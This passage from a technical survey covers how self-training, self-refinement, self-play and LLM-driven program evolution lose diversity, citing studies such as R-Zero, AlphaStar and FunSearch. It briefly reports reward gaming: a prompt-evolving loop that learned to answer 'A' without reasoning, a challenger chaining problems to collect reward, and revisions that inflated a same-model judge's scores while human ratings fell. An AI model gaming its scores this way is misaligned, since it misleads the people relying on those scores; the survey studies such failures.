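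Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model stays within a fixed distance of the real data if curated images, each chosen from K candidates, make up less than 1/K of the training set. The limit is 1/K because choosing one image from K can raise an image's share at most K-fold. They tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by generating 50,000 images per round and keeping 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that the image showed an airplane, nearly all the output was airplanes after ten rounds. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. This reward wasn't designed to favor any class, but the class proportions drifted apart because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When two-thirds of the training images were real, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average reward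 still rose. The proof doesn't cover that mixture when K is three or more, so the proven limit is probably stricter than necessary.

The real data has to contain the strategies worth keeping and outweigh bad curation. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a small amount of real data was not enough when some curators were malicious. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) considers users whose tastes change with what the model shows them. If people come to like what they often see, a style's fitness rises with its frequency. The paper gives a method for choosing the reference data and its weight together to steer where such a loop settles.

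Fresh human data can be expensive or unavailable, and *No Model Required* (2026) points out that the standard remedies for collapse need it in every round. The paper proposes filtering generated text by its entropy rate, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. The theorems of Ferbach and colleagues also hold when the reference data comes from the first model, which suggests that a developer could instead store that model's correct solutions and mix some of them into every later round. This would preserve the first model's methods but add no new ones.

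### Variety over the rounds

Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, ran several rounds of self-training on three models with seven or eight billion parameters, drawing 50 solutions per problem. Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 41.6% to 53.9% in five rounds. Across models and tasks, gains levelled off after four or five rounds. Given up to 64 tries, the first-round version of Mistral-7B could already solve nearly all the problems that the model had learned to solve. Later rounds had therefore mostly taught it to give on its first try an answer it could already find.

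Meanwhile, its solutions became more alike. Wu and colleagues counted distinct word sequences and distinct equations, and used embeddings to compare meanings. All three measures of variety fell, for both correct and incorrect solutions. They also fell under direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution. This counts against Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's prediction that DPO makes correct solutions equally likely, although DPO kept slightly more variety in meaning than plain fine-tuning.

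In *B-STaR*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B for nine rounds on the MATH benchmark, with 32 solutions per problem. When the filter checked only final answers, the proportion of distinct equations among correct solutions dropped sharply. Adding a reward model that scored each step stopped the decline. They suggest that an answer-only filter favours uniform reasoning, but did not test this explanation separately. Their method, B-STaR, sets a new sampling temperature and filter threshold each round to get many correct solutions and few wrong ones in the training data. Pass@32 kept improving with this method.

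The more recent *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (2026) reports that self-training strengthens surface markers while complex sentence structure disappears. A vocabulary count could therefore miss much of the loss.

Training several models instead of one can help in long runs. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) trained groups of 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models for ten rounds on text that each group had jointly produced, divided equally among its models. A single model did best for the first two or three rounds because it had the most data. Its predictions then quickly got worse, while the group of 16 started badly and improved. The best number of models grew with the number of rounds.

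### One draft has no rivals

Self-refinement usually keeps one draft at a time, so there is no variance in fitness for selection to act on, and any improvement has to come from the rewriting.

Suppose each rewrite corrects a wrong answer 15% of the time and spoils a right answer 5% of the time. With repeated rewrites, accuracy moves towards 0.15/(0.15 + 0.05), or 75%, from any starting point. A model that starts at 50% improves, but one that starts at 95% falls to 91% after one rewrite and 88% after two. Jie Huang and colleagues measured a similar decline in 2023, when they asked GPT-4 to review and correct its own answers to GSM8K problems without outside feedback. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% and then to 89.0%.

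The loop can compare each rewrite with the previous draft and keep the better one, but this selects only between two closely related texts. A rewrite usually keeps the draft's approach. When it does switch, it often looks worse until the model has developed the new approach, so the loop rejects it. The first draft therefore tends to determine the strategy, much as the opening does in the reasoning models that Zhou and Li studied.

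Sampling several drafts before refining any of them gives the loop more than one approach to choose from. If 30% of first drafts take an approach that can succeed, a loop that starts with one draft has a 30% chance of having such an approach, and a loop that starts with five independent drafts has an 83% chance of having at least one. Writing and refining five drafts takes about five times as much compute, and the loop still has to identify the best one at the end. Some loops extend this idea by maintaining a population of candidates throughout, as the section on evolving programs describes.

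### When the writer is also the judge

A model that judges its own work has trouble recognising the best draft. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measured how much models gain from filtering their own answers. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and scored each answer once. The gain was the accuracy of the answers it kept minus the accuracy of all its answers. When the models scored answers from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often, and a loop can't use these scores to choose between drafts that all got a 10.

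The gain varied greatly by task. On trivia questions it was below one percentage point, presumably because a model can't check a fact it hasn't learned. On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained, but their gains were large. A 72-billion-parameter model solved 9% of the puzzles, while 26% of the answers it kept were correct.

In the paper, models with 7 to 72 billion parameters were repeatedly trained on the GSM8K answers they had accepted. At every size, the gain from filtering was close to zero after two or three rounds. Pass@k rose at small k and fell at large k.

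This is surprising because filtering should keep raising accuracy. If a model accepts 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1.5. From 60%, accuracy would rise to 69%, 77% and 84% in three rounds and continue to rise. The gain can vanish early only if the acceptance rates change. Filtering removes the mistakes that the model can detect, so the remaining mistakes pass as easily as right answers. The paper suggests a related cause, which is that models converge on wrong answers because they fail to verify rare correct ones.

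Models also tend to prefer their own writing. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng asked language models to compare their own news summaries with those written by other models and by people. The models rated their own summaries higher than human readers did. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Fine-tuning models to recognise their own text better strengthened the preference, which suggests that familiarity drives part of it.

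Some of this preference may be deserved, since a strong model often writes the better answer. In 2025, Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues separated deserved preference from bias by using mathematics, factual and coding questions with known answers. Much of the capable models' self-preference was justified. But when a strong model's own answer was wrong, the model was especially likely to prefer it anyway. Reasoning at length before judging reduced this bias.

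In self-refinement, this bias can build up from draft to draft. In 2024, Wenda Xu and colleagues tested six language models on translation, constrained writing and mathematics, and compared the models' scores for their own output with outside measures of quality. Refinement made the text more fluent but widened the gap between the models' scores and the outside measures. Larger models and accurate outside feedback reduced the bias. In another 2024 experiment, Jane Pan and colleagues had a language model revise essays to get higher ratings from a judge that ran on the same model. The judge's ratings rose with each revision, while human readers' ratings stayed flat or fell. The gap depended on the size of the model and on whether the writer and the judge were given the same conversation history.

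Selecting drafts by a biased score produces this pattern even if no draft is written to deceive the judge. Suppose the quality of drafts varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the judge's score also reflects tastes unrelated to quality, which add variation with a standard deviation of 2 points. Picking the highest-scoring of eight drafts raises the score by 3.2 points on average but quality by only 0.6. More drafts would increase both numbers in the same ratio. A better judge would raise quality's share of the gain, and *Mind the Gap* found that filtering the same answers with a more capable model increased the gain in accuracy.

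### Restarts and averaged weights

Some self-training loops, including STaR, restart from the original model in each round and fine-tune it on the newest solutions. Restarting discards changes to the weights but keeps changes to the data. If the model fits its data exactly, restarting makes no difference, because the new model uses each strategy as often as it appears in the data.

*Break Step* (2026) used a self-training loop with models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each generation, the model continued 4,200 prompts, a quality filter kept 2,100 of the continuations, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on them. Vocabulary still narrowed, faster in some models than in others, even though only text passed from one generation to the next. Restarting from the original model can still help if training is short enough for that model's habits to survive.

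Averaging the weights of an early and a late version of a model preserves some of those habits. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned small models on worked solutions to mathematics problems for ten passes through the data. Pass@1 kept rising, but pass@k at larger k peaked early and then fell. They then averaged the weights saved after the first pass with those saved after the last. The averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the late version and a higher pass@k than the early one. On MATH500, it did 5% to 7% better than the late version when a reward model or a majority vote chose among several answers.

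Dang and colleagues attribute the loss of pass@k to how unevenly success is spread across problems. A model that solves every problem half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@4 of 94%, while one that always solves the same half of the problems scores 50% on both. Longer fine-tuning made success more uneven, and averaging partly reversed this. Raising the sampling temperature also made success more even but lowered average accuracy.

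Averaging needs only a stored copy of the early weights. GRPO also reached a higher pass@1 with less data when it started from the averaged model. However, the solutions in this experiment came from a fixed dataset, so it is still unknown how well averaging works over many rounds in which the model generates its own training data.

### When to stop

Since accuracy levels off after a few rounds while variety continues to fall, stopping early is the easiest remedy, but it is hard to tell whether accuracy has stopped improving or only paused. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (Yin, Liu and Qi, 2026) presents a test for loops that repeatedly edit a prompt or a written set of instructions. These loops keep one version at a time and replace it when a new one scores higher on a validation set.

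The test compares the new and current versions on each validation task, even when the loop rejects the new version, and bets that the average improvement is below a chosen minimum, here one percentage point. With a betting fraction of 0.2, a task that the new version gets wrong and the current version gets right multiplies the stake by 1.202. The opposite result multiplies it by 0.802, and a tie by 1.002. If the new version gains 4 tasks out of 200 and loses 10, the stake grows 3.8-fold. The loop stops when the stake reaches 20, which would take three such rounds. A new series of bets starts every round so that early progress doesn't obscure a later plateau. The series with the largest stake indicates when progress probably ended, and the method returns the version from just before that point.

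| Benchmark | Stopped at round | Full run | Tokens saved | Test accuracy, early stop | Test accuracy, full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 4 | 40 | 91.6% | 82.4% | 82.0% |
| GSM8K | 4 | 40 | 89.8% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| OfficeQA | 8 | 16 | 48.4% | 32.6% | 33.7% |

None of the differences in accuracy is statistically clear, though the OfficeQA evaluation was too small to rule out a loss of several points. On a spreadsheet benchmark where the loop was still improving at round 11, the test did not stop the loop early.

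Stopping can also prevent a collapse onto a worthless strategy. On LiveMath, a multiple-choice benchmark, the full run adopted an instruction at round 16 to answer "A" without reasoning. The instruction scored well because "A" was the correct answer unusually often. With the test, the loop stopped at round 8 and returned the version from round 1. The test detected only the long stretch without progress that came before the trick. A loop that found the same trick in its second round would have appeared to be improving quickly.

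## Self-play, where the score depends on the opponents

In self-play, a learner practises a game against copies of itself, so a strategy's score depends on what the copies are playing. If most of them prepare for an early attack, early attacks stop winning and another strategy starts to win. Fitness is therefore frequency-dependent, even though nobody added a bonus for rarity. Whether this keeps many strategies in use depends on the game.

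### Hawks, doves and separate learners

The hawk-dove game from the first section, with a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 4, is a favourable case because both strategies survive, with the population settling at half hawks and half doves. The share of hawks p changes at the rate p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), so small deviations from an even split halve about every 1.4 units of time. Chance rarely eliminates either strategy from a large population. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) notes that the average time until one disappears grows exponentially with population size.

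The even split is stable only because hawks and doves belong to one population. Suppose instead that two separate learners play only each other, choosing hawk with probabilities x and y. Then x changes at the rate x(1 − x)(1 − 2y). If y is slightly above one half, x falls, which makes hawk a better choice for the other learner, so y rises further. Each learner eventually collapses onto a single strategy, with one always playing hawk and the other always playing dove.

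### Rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1. Under the replicator equation, rock's share grows in proportion to the share of scissors minus the share of paper, and likewise for the other two. The three growth rates add up to zero, so the product of the three shares never changes. From a start of 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, each share keeps swinging between 19% and 50%, so no strategy disappears and the mixture never settles.

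Real learners take finite steps, so their cycles widen. The finite-step rule from the bandit section, which game theorists call Hedge or multiplicative weights, multiplies each share by exp(η × payoff) before rescaling. The average payoff is always zero, but the exponential function curves upwards, so the shares add up to more than one before rescaling, and rescaling shrinks their product. With η = 1, the first step from 50, 25 and 25% reduces the product by 4.6%. *On algorithmically boosting fixed-point computations* (2023) proves that the learner moves ever further from the even mix. At a constant learning rate, it eventually spends nearly all its time close to pure rock, pure paper or pure scissors, switching from one to the next. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds the same concentration on single strategies when learning is noisy. A snapshot of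 the learner would therefore show a collapse onto one strategy, but which strategy would depend on when the snapshot was taken.

A finite population loses strategies permanently. Schütt and Claussen (2010), in *Mean extinction times in cyclic coevolutionary rock-paper-scissors dynamics*, simulated three ways of copying strategies in a population of N players. The first strategy died out after an average of about 0.54 N² steps, or 5,400 for 100 players. A second soon followed, because once scissors is gone, for example, paper beats rock, the only other strategy left. This average did not depend on how strongly selection favoured the winners, so this kind of competition protects variety no better than drift alone. But if a loss subtracts less from a player's payoff than a win adds, an even mix of the three strategies becomes stable and the time to extinction grows exponentially with N. If a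 loss subtracts more than a win adds, the first strategy disappears sooner.

### What a little mutation does

Mutation can turn the endless cycle into a stable mixture. Abe, Sakamoto and Iwasaki (2022), in *Mutation-Driven Follow the Regularized Leader for Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Games*, start from a standard learning rule that chooses the probabilities with the best total payoff so far, minus a penalty for concentrating them. With an entropy penalty and very small steps, this rule follows the replicator equation. They add a pull towards a reference mixture c:

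dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) + μ(cᵢ − pᵢ)

In any two-player zero-sum game, any positive μ makes the learners approach a single resting point exponentially fast. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference strategy, that point is playing each move a third of the time. At μ = 0.01, small deviations from it halve about every 69 units of time, or roughly six cycles.

The resulting error is small. Setting the equation to zero gives fᵢ − f̄ = μ(1 − cᵢ/pᵢ), which is always less than μ, so neither player could gain more than μ by switching strategy. To remove this error, Abe and colleagues periodically reset the reference to the learner's current mixture.

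Learning in finite steps requires a higher mutation rate, because mutation has to pull the strategies inwards faster than the steps make them spiral outwards. Near the even mix, the mutation rate μ must be above about η/6, which is 0.017 at a learning rate η of 0.1. In Abe and colleagues' simulations, their method also settled when each player saw only the payoff of the move it had just made, while two standard methods did not.

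### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind had to deal with such cycles when it trained AlphaStar, an agent that plays the real-time strategy video game StarCraft II. The agent reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players. The paper *AlphaStar* (2019) describes forgetting as the main weakness of plain self-play. An agent learns to beat its current self and loses the ability to beat an earlier one, much as a player might move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

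DeepMind also describes a feedback loop that is missing from the simple games. Some strategies take longer to learn than others. An agent that neglects them plays them badly, so they seem weak, and it neglects them further. This is positive frequency dependence, where a strategy scores worse when it is rare, and it can outweigh any advantage of surprise.

The remedy was to keep old opponents. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of choosing them in a simplified setting with one map and one match-up. The Elo rating measures playing strength against a fixed set of test agents. The last column gives the agent's lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training.

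| Training opponents | Elo | Win rate against worst past opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Current self | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hardest ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current self, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play looks almost as good as the best method on Elo, where a 21-point gap means the higher-rated player wins about 53% of games. Its forgetting shows up only in games against its old versions. Training only against old versions prevented the forgetting but slowed learning badly.

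The full league added two kinds of exploiter, agents trained to find weaknesses. Main exploiters play only against the current main agents, and league exploiters look for weaknesses shared by the whole league. DeepMind periodically reset both kinds to an agent trained on human games, so they kept attacking from fresh starting points. In the simplified setting, adding main exploiters raised the main agent's Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. A measure of how well the league resists exploitation rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%.

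Much of the variety came from human data. An agent trained without it reached an Elo of only 149, while one that started by imitating human games reached 1,020. A penalty for departing from the imitating agent raised this to 1,400, and rewarding the agent for following openings sampled from human games raised it to 1,540. The penalty works like mutation towards a reference mixture of human strategies. The league also used a lot of computation, training twelve agents for 44 days on 32 specialised chips each, and it accumulated almost 900 frozen players.

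*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) generalizes the idea of keeping old opponents with a method called *policy-space response oracles*. The method starts with one policy per player, plays all the policies against each other, and records the results in a table. From the table it computes a mixture of opponents, trains a new policy to do as well as possible against that mixture, adds the policy to the set, and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner cycles forever if the mixture contains only the newest opponent. If the mixture is the equilibrium of the table, a learner that starts with rock adds paper and then scissors, after which the mixture is even and no policy can beat it. With two players and k policies each, the table needs k² pairings, so long runs take a lot of computation.

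### A challenger and a solver

Language-model self-play usually has two roles. A challenger writes problems and a solver answers them. In R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, both start as copies of the same model and take turns training while the other stays frozen. The solver answers each new problem several times, and s is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. The challenger's reward is

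min(s, 1 − s) − repetition penalty

If five of ten answers agree, the first term is 0.5, and if nine agree, it is 0.1. The penalty is the fraction of the current batch with similar wording. The solver then trains on problems of medium difficulty, using its own majority vote as the answer key.

The reward favors new kinds of problems, because once the solver masters one kind, s approaches 1 and the challenger's reward for it disappears. But R-Zero's repetition penalty compares only the wording of problems within a batch, so the challenger can avoid it by changing a problem's story or by repeating a problem from an earlier batch. For example, a farm with chickens and rabbits, 10 heads and 28 legs, leads to the same equations as a car park with motorcycles and cars, 10 vehicles and 28 wheels.

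*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of repetition. R-Zero's penalty fell, which suggested growing variety, but the problems increasingly resembled one another and those of earlier rounds. The share of new problems that a language model judged equivalent to an earlier one rose from 71% to 84%. A four-billion-parameter solver averaged 49.1% on seven mathematics benchmarks after three rounds but 42.9% after five, almost back to its untrained score of 42.6%.

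Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, measured the narrowing by sorting problems by meaning into 128 clusters. The untrained model's problems fell into 89 clusters. After R-Zero training, they fell into 65, and one cluster held 951 problems, nearly all about when one polynomial divides another. Mishra's reported entropies correspond to an effective number of 31 clusters before training and 13 after.

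The loss can happen very early. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV et al., 2026) reports nearly all of it between the first and second rounds, while the paper's measure of repeated wording stayed flat. In the eight-billion-parameter run, the solver's average score on the challenger's problems rose from 71% to 92%, above the 70% limit for training material. By the fifth round, the challenger had not kept up with the solver, and only 6.4% of new problems were of suitable difficulty.

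### Three remedies

R-Diverse keeps a memory of past problems and reduces the challenger's reward when a new problem resembles any of them. To measure resemblance, a coding model writes a short program that solves each problem, and the system compares the programs instead of the wordings, so the farm and car park problems count as near-duplicates. The solver also revisits some old problems so that it does not forget them. The share of repeated problems fell from 59% to 53% over the rounds. Removing the memory component lowered the final average by 3.0 points, and removing the comparison of programs lowered it by 2.1.

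Mishra's method, Prism, multiplies the reward for suitable difficulty by

1 + λ exp(−n/n̄)

where n is a running count of problems in the same cluster and n̄ is the average count over all clusters. With λ = 5, a problem from an unvisited cluster earns 6 times the basic reward and one from an average cluster 2.8 times. Problems that are too easy or too hard earn nothing, however rare they are. The challenger then covered 107 clusters, with an effective number of 56, and each round took only 1.7% longer.

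MATH-500 accuracy varied with the strength of the bonus. It was 81.0% at λ = 5, but 78.3% at λ = 1 and 78.8% at λ = 8, both below R-Zero's 79.6%. These gaps are only a handful of problems each, so the best value is uncertain. Prism measures coverage with the same clusters it rewards, as Mishra acknowledges, so the benchmark results are better evidence than the cluster counts.

Vocabulary dropout, from Dineen and colleagues, bars the challenger from using a random 15% or 25% of its vocabulary and draws a new selection for each batch. This is a form of mutation rather than a reward, since it forces the challenger off its usual phrases regardless of score. An 8-billion-parameter solver gained 4.4 points with 25% barred, while a smaller one gained a point with 15% barred and lost nearly two with 25%.

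| Remedy | Solver size | Rounds | R-Zero | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Diverse | 4 billion | 5 | 42.9% | 52.6% |
| R-Diverse | 8 billion | 5 | 53.1% | 56.5% |
| Prism | 4 billion | 4 | 49.9% | 52.5% |
| Vocabulary dropout, 15% | 4 billion | 5 | 38.3% | 39.3% |
| Vocabulary dropout, 25% | 8 billion | 5 | 39.4% | 43.8% |

The scores are averages over different mathematics benchmarks, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. The first row also makes R-Diverse look better than it should, because R-Zero would have scored 49.1% if stopped after its third round.

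These loops can produce wrong answers as well as narrow problems. In Dineen and colleagues' runs, the challenger's answers became less reliable with or without dropout, and by the last round only 32% to 39% were correct. To separate the effect of variety from that of wrong answers, the researchers kept only problems whose answers an outside model confirmed, and trained a fresh four-billion-parameter model on them. It averaged 41.3% with the problems from dropout and 38.2% with those from R-Zero, so the more varied problems were better training material even with the wrong answers removed.

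### Why two roles are not a league

The solver is frozen while the challenger trains. Garrido-Merchán notes that a learner can treat other players as a fixed environment only when they are frozen. During the phase, a problem's difficulty reward therefore depends only on the problem, as in ordinary RLVR, and training can concentrate on whichever template already works. The solver's improvement changes the rewards only in the next phase. By then the challenger may hardly ever write any other kind of problem, and GRPO cannot reinforce a kind of problem that the challenger never samples.

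The challenger also has an easier job than an exploiter in StarCraft. An exploiter has to beat an opponent that is trying to win, and has to find a new weakness whenever the opponent fixes an old one. A challenger only has to keep problems at medium difficulty. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) points out that the challenger can do this by adjusting a single parameter, or by chaining problems together and requiring the solver to get them all right. If the solver gets each problem right 80% of the time, it completes a chain of three 51% of the time. When the solver improves to 90%, a chain of six brings the success rate back to 53%. The challenger can collect nearly the full reward this way without writing a new kind of problem.

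Self-play can lose variety even with a reliable checker. In Absolute Zero, one model writes coding tasks and solves them, and running the code checks the answers. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that entropy still fell during training. It fell more slowly when the model was trained only as a solver, probably because training both roles put twice the pressure on the same parameters. But leaving the task-writing role untrained gives up the adaptation that self-play was meant to provide.

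Two copies of one model probably also share blind spots. If the model rarely generates geometry problems, the solver gets little practice at them. In Mishra's experiment, restarting the challenger from the latest solver lowered MATH-500 accuracy by half a point on its own, and helped only when combined with the rarity bonus. A stronger challenger doesn't necessarily help either. When Dineen and colleagues paired an eight-billion-parameter challenger with a four-billion-parameter solver, the solver did about as well as with a challenger of its own size, and adding dropout made the solver's performance worse.

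R-Diverse's memory provides one part of a league because old problems continue to affect the rewards. But it stores only the problems, not the challengers that wrote them, so earlier challengers cannot adapt their questions to the current solver. A system closer to AlphaStar's league would keep several challengers with separate parameters, reset some of them regularly, and reward each for finding problems that the solver fails and the other challengers have missed. It would also need a reliable answer key, because a badly posed question can make the solver fail just as easily as a hard one.

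## Language models that evolve programs

A language model can also drive the search for better programs without any training. The loop keeps a store of programs outside the model. In each round, the loop picks one or two as parents, shows them to the model and asks for an improved version. An evaluator runs the new program, scores it and adds it to the store if it works.

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) introduced FunSearch, a well-known loop of this kind from Google DeepMind. Its prompt contains two stored programs, labelled versions 0 and 1 in order of score, and the model writes version 2. One problem was to find the largest set of points in an eight-dimensional grid, three points wide in each direction, with no three on a line. FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before, but in only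 4 of 140 runs. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) extended the approach from single functions to whole files of code.

In these loops, the population is the set of stored programs that still have a real chance of becoming parents. The model's rewrites are the mutations, and the rule for picking parents sets the strength of selection. FunSearch picks a group of programs with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the group's score. This is the softmax formula from the bandit section, so selection is stronger when T is low. FunSearch repeatedly lowers T steadily as programs accumulate and then returns it to its starting value, so selection gradually strengthens before becoming weak again.

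A strategy can stay in the store for the whole run and still be lost in practice because the loop never picks it as a parent.

### Takeover time

Günter Rudolph defines takeover time as the expected number of rounds of selection, without mutation, until a population that starts with one copy of its best member contains only copies of that member. Goldberg and Deb calculated it for several selection rules in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* (1991). One was tournament selection, which fills each place in the next generation by drawing s programs at random and copying the best one.

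Let Q be the share of programs other than the best one. A tournament copies one of these only if all s entrants come from that share, so Q becomes Q^s after one generation and Q^(s^t) after t generations. Starting with one best program among n, and stopping when only one other program is left, gives approximately

t* = (ln n + ln ln n) / ln s

For 100 programs, the numerator is 6.13, so takeover takes about 8.8 generations with tournaments of two and 2.7 with tournaments of ten. A larger population hardly helps, since takeover among 10,000 programs would take only 16.5 generations with tournaments of two.

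The size of the advantage does not appear in the formula, because a tournament only ranks programs. With tournaments of two, a program that scores 0.1% higher than the rest needs nine generations to go from 1% to 99% of the population, whereas it would need about 9,200 if the loop copied programs in proportion to their scores.

The formula also leaves out chance. With 100 tournaments of two, the best program has a 13% chance of entering none of them, and its line has about a 20% chance of eventually dying out. Under proportional copying, a slightly better program is much more likely to be lost, as the fixation probabilities in the first section showed.

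New approaches are usually at a further disadvantage because their first version is rough. Suppose an old approach scores 0.80 after many rounds of tuning, while a new one scores 0.70 in its first draft but could reach 0.90 with the same tuning. At T = 0.01, FunSearch's rule would select the old approach 22,000 times as often as the new one. Strong selection would therefore discard the new approach before anyone learned how good it was.

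### Rewrites that return to familiar ideas

After one strategy takes over, new strategies can come only from mutation. In the simplest models of evolution, mutation moves equally good strategies towards equal shares of the population. A language model's rewrites instead move the population towards the approaches the model produces most often. If 70% of rewrites use approach A, 25% use B and 5% use C, whatever the parent, then three equally good approaches settle at those same shares in a large population. More rewriting therefore brings back A much more often than C.

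The prompt adds a second bias, because the model tends to write programs similar to the ones it contains. *PACEvolve* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that program-evolving agents often chose ideas similar to those in their context over new ones. Runs that did not find a good solution within the first few rounds seldom found one later.

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* that sampling alone cannot easily escape such habits. Under their assumptions, nearly all long outputs of a model fall in a narrow band of total log-probability. Splicing together parts of independent outputs can produce candidates outside the band. Their stated result is only that this happens with some positive probability, and such candidates need not be good. Still, the result is a reason to combine parents instead of only extending one.

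Biased mutation also has advantages. Random edits to code mostly break it, while a model trained on human code usually writes code that runs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that FunSearch favoured short, symmetric programs, and used a symmetry they found in one to narrow a later search. That search raised the lower bound on a related mathematical constant from 2.2184 to 2.2202.

### Islands

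FunSearch slows takeover by dividing its programs into islands, which are separate populations that never share parents. Every four hours it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest. It then restarts each with a copy of the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. A winning program can fill its own island quickly but can spread to another only at a reset.

The resets still eventually spread one lineage across the islands. With ten islands, if survival is unrelated to ancestry, two randomly chosen islands last shared an ancestor an average of 6.4 resets earlier, or about 26 hours. A lineage that keeps scoring higher spreads faster.

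Islands protect against bad luck better than against a bias they all share. If the model chooses approach C 5% of the time when it starts from scratch, there is a 77% chance that none of five islands starts with it.

Yan and colleagues compared one island with two when evolving GPU kernels, small programs that each perform a single operation on a graphics chip. Two islands produced the faster kernel in 13 of 16 cases. One island did better in the other three, and one of its kernels took less than half as long to run as the two-island version. The islands exchanged ideas by a more flexible rule than FunSearch's, described below, so the comparison tests the whole two-island design, including that rule.

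### Archives

MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, prevents takeover by restricting which programs compete with each other. The designer chooses some features, such as a program's length and its memory use, and divides their possible values into a grid. Each cell keeps only the highest-scoring program whose features fall within its range. A long program that scores 0.9 can't replace a short one that scores 0.6, because they belong to different cells.

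An archive protects different strategies only if they differ in the features that define its cells. If those features are program length and memory use, two proof methods whose programs match on both compete for one cell, and the loop keeps only one. Fitness sharing has a similar problem because it depends on how closeness between solutions is defined. An archive also divides rewrites among many programs, so if a loop picks parents evenly from 100 filled cells, the best program gets only 1% of them.

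AlphaEvolve combines ideas from MAP-Elites with islands. In its developers' tests, a version that gave the model the same initial program every time did clearly worse on matrix multiplication and on a sphere-packing problem. This shows that building on earlier programs helps, but a loop that stored only one program could also do that, so the result is little evidence about whether the MAP-Elites grid helps.

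The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang and colleagues (2025), has an archive without a grid. Its programs are coding agents that edit their own code, and it keeps every version that can still edit code. An agent with benchmark score a and c working children becomes a parent with probability proportional to

1/(1 + exp(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + c)

An agent that scores 50% and has nine children gets a weight of 0.05, while one that scores 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so the loop is more than twice as likely to pick the second. This is negative frequency dependence, where the number of children measures how common a lineage is.

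Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. A version without the archive, which always edited its latest working agent, gained only a few points. Unlike a greedy loop, which goes back to its best agent after a bad edit, this version had to continue from the bad edit. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that being able to go back helps, but weaker evidence that keeping many lineages does.

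### Specialists and near-duplicates

GEPA, which Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2025, evolves prompts instead of programs, but its rule for choosing parents would also work for programs. An average score hides which tasks a candidate solves. If prompt A solves eight of ten tasks and prompt B solves only one, but A fails that one, B may contain something A lacks. GEPA keeps any candidate that has the best score on at least one task, unless another candidate makes it redundant. The probability that it then picks a candidate as a parent is proportional to the number of tasks on which that candidate is best.

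The developers compared this rule with a greedy one that always rewrites the prompt with the best average score, using an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on four benchmarks. The average score was 48.8% before optimisation, 54.9% with the greedy rule and 61.3% with GEPA's. On an instruction-following benchmark, the greedy rule lowered the score from 36.9% to 30.4%, while GEPA's raised it to 38.6%. GEPA's rule does let some candidates survive by luck, since one lucky answer to a hard task is enough.

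ShinkaEvolve, released by Sakana AI in 2025, rejects near-duplicate programs before evaluating them. It computes an embedding of each new program and compares it with the embeddings of stored programs. If the similarity is above a threshold such as 0.95, a language model judges whether the difference matters, and if it does not, the loop asks for another rewrite. Removing near-duplicates does not ensure that the model will propose a different approach. In the developers' circle-packing tests, the embedding filter helped and the extra judge added little.

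### PACEvolve

Yan and colleagues ran more than 200 evolution experiments of 1,000 steps each and identified three ways the loops fail. In context pollution, the record of past attempts fills with failures, and the model keeps proposing variations of them. In mode collapse, the model keeps refining one idea and stops exploring. In weak collaboration, islands copy from one another on a fixed schedule, which can interrupt an island that is improving or leave a stuck one waiting.

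PACEvolve tries to limit context pollution by separating ideas from the experiments that test them. A language model checks whether each proposal is a new idea or a variant of an old one. The loop keeps at most five ideas under consideration, summarises an idea's history when it exceeds 20 experiments, and records rejected attempts so the model does not repeat them.

Against mode collapse, it tracks how quickly each island improves. If the error has fallen from 0.10 to 0.09 and the target is zero, the island has closed a tenth of the remaining gap, so its progress R is 0.1. A step without improvement has R = 0. The loop keeps a running average called momentum:

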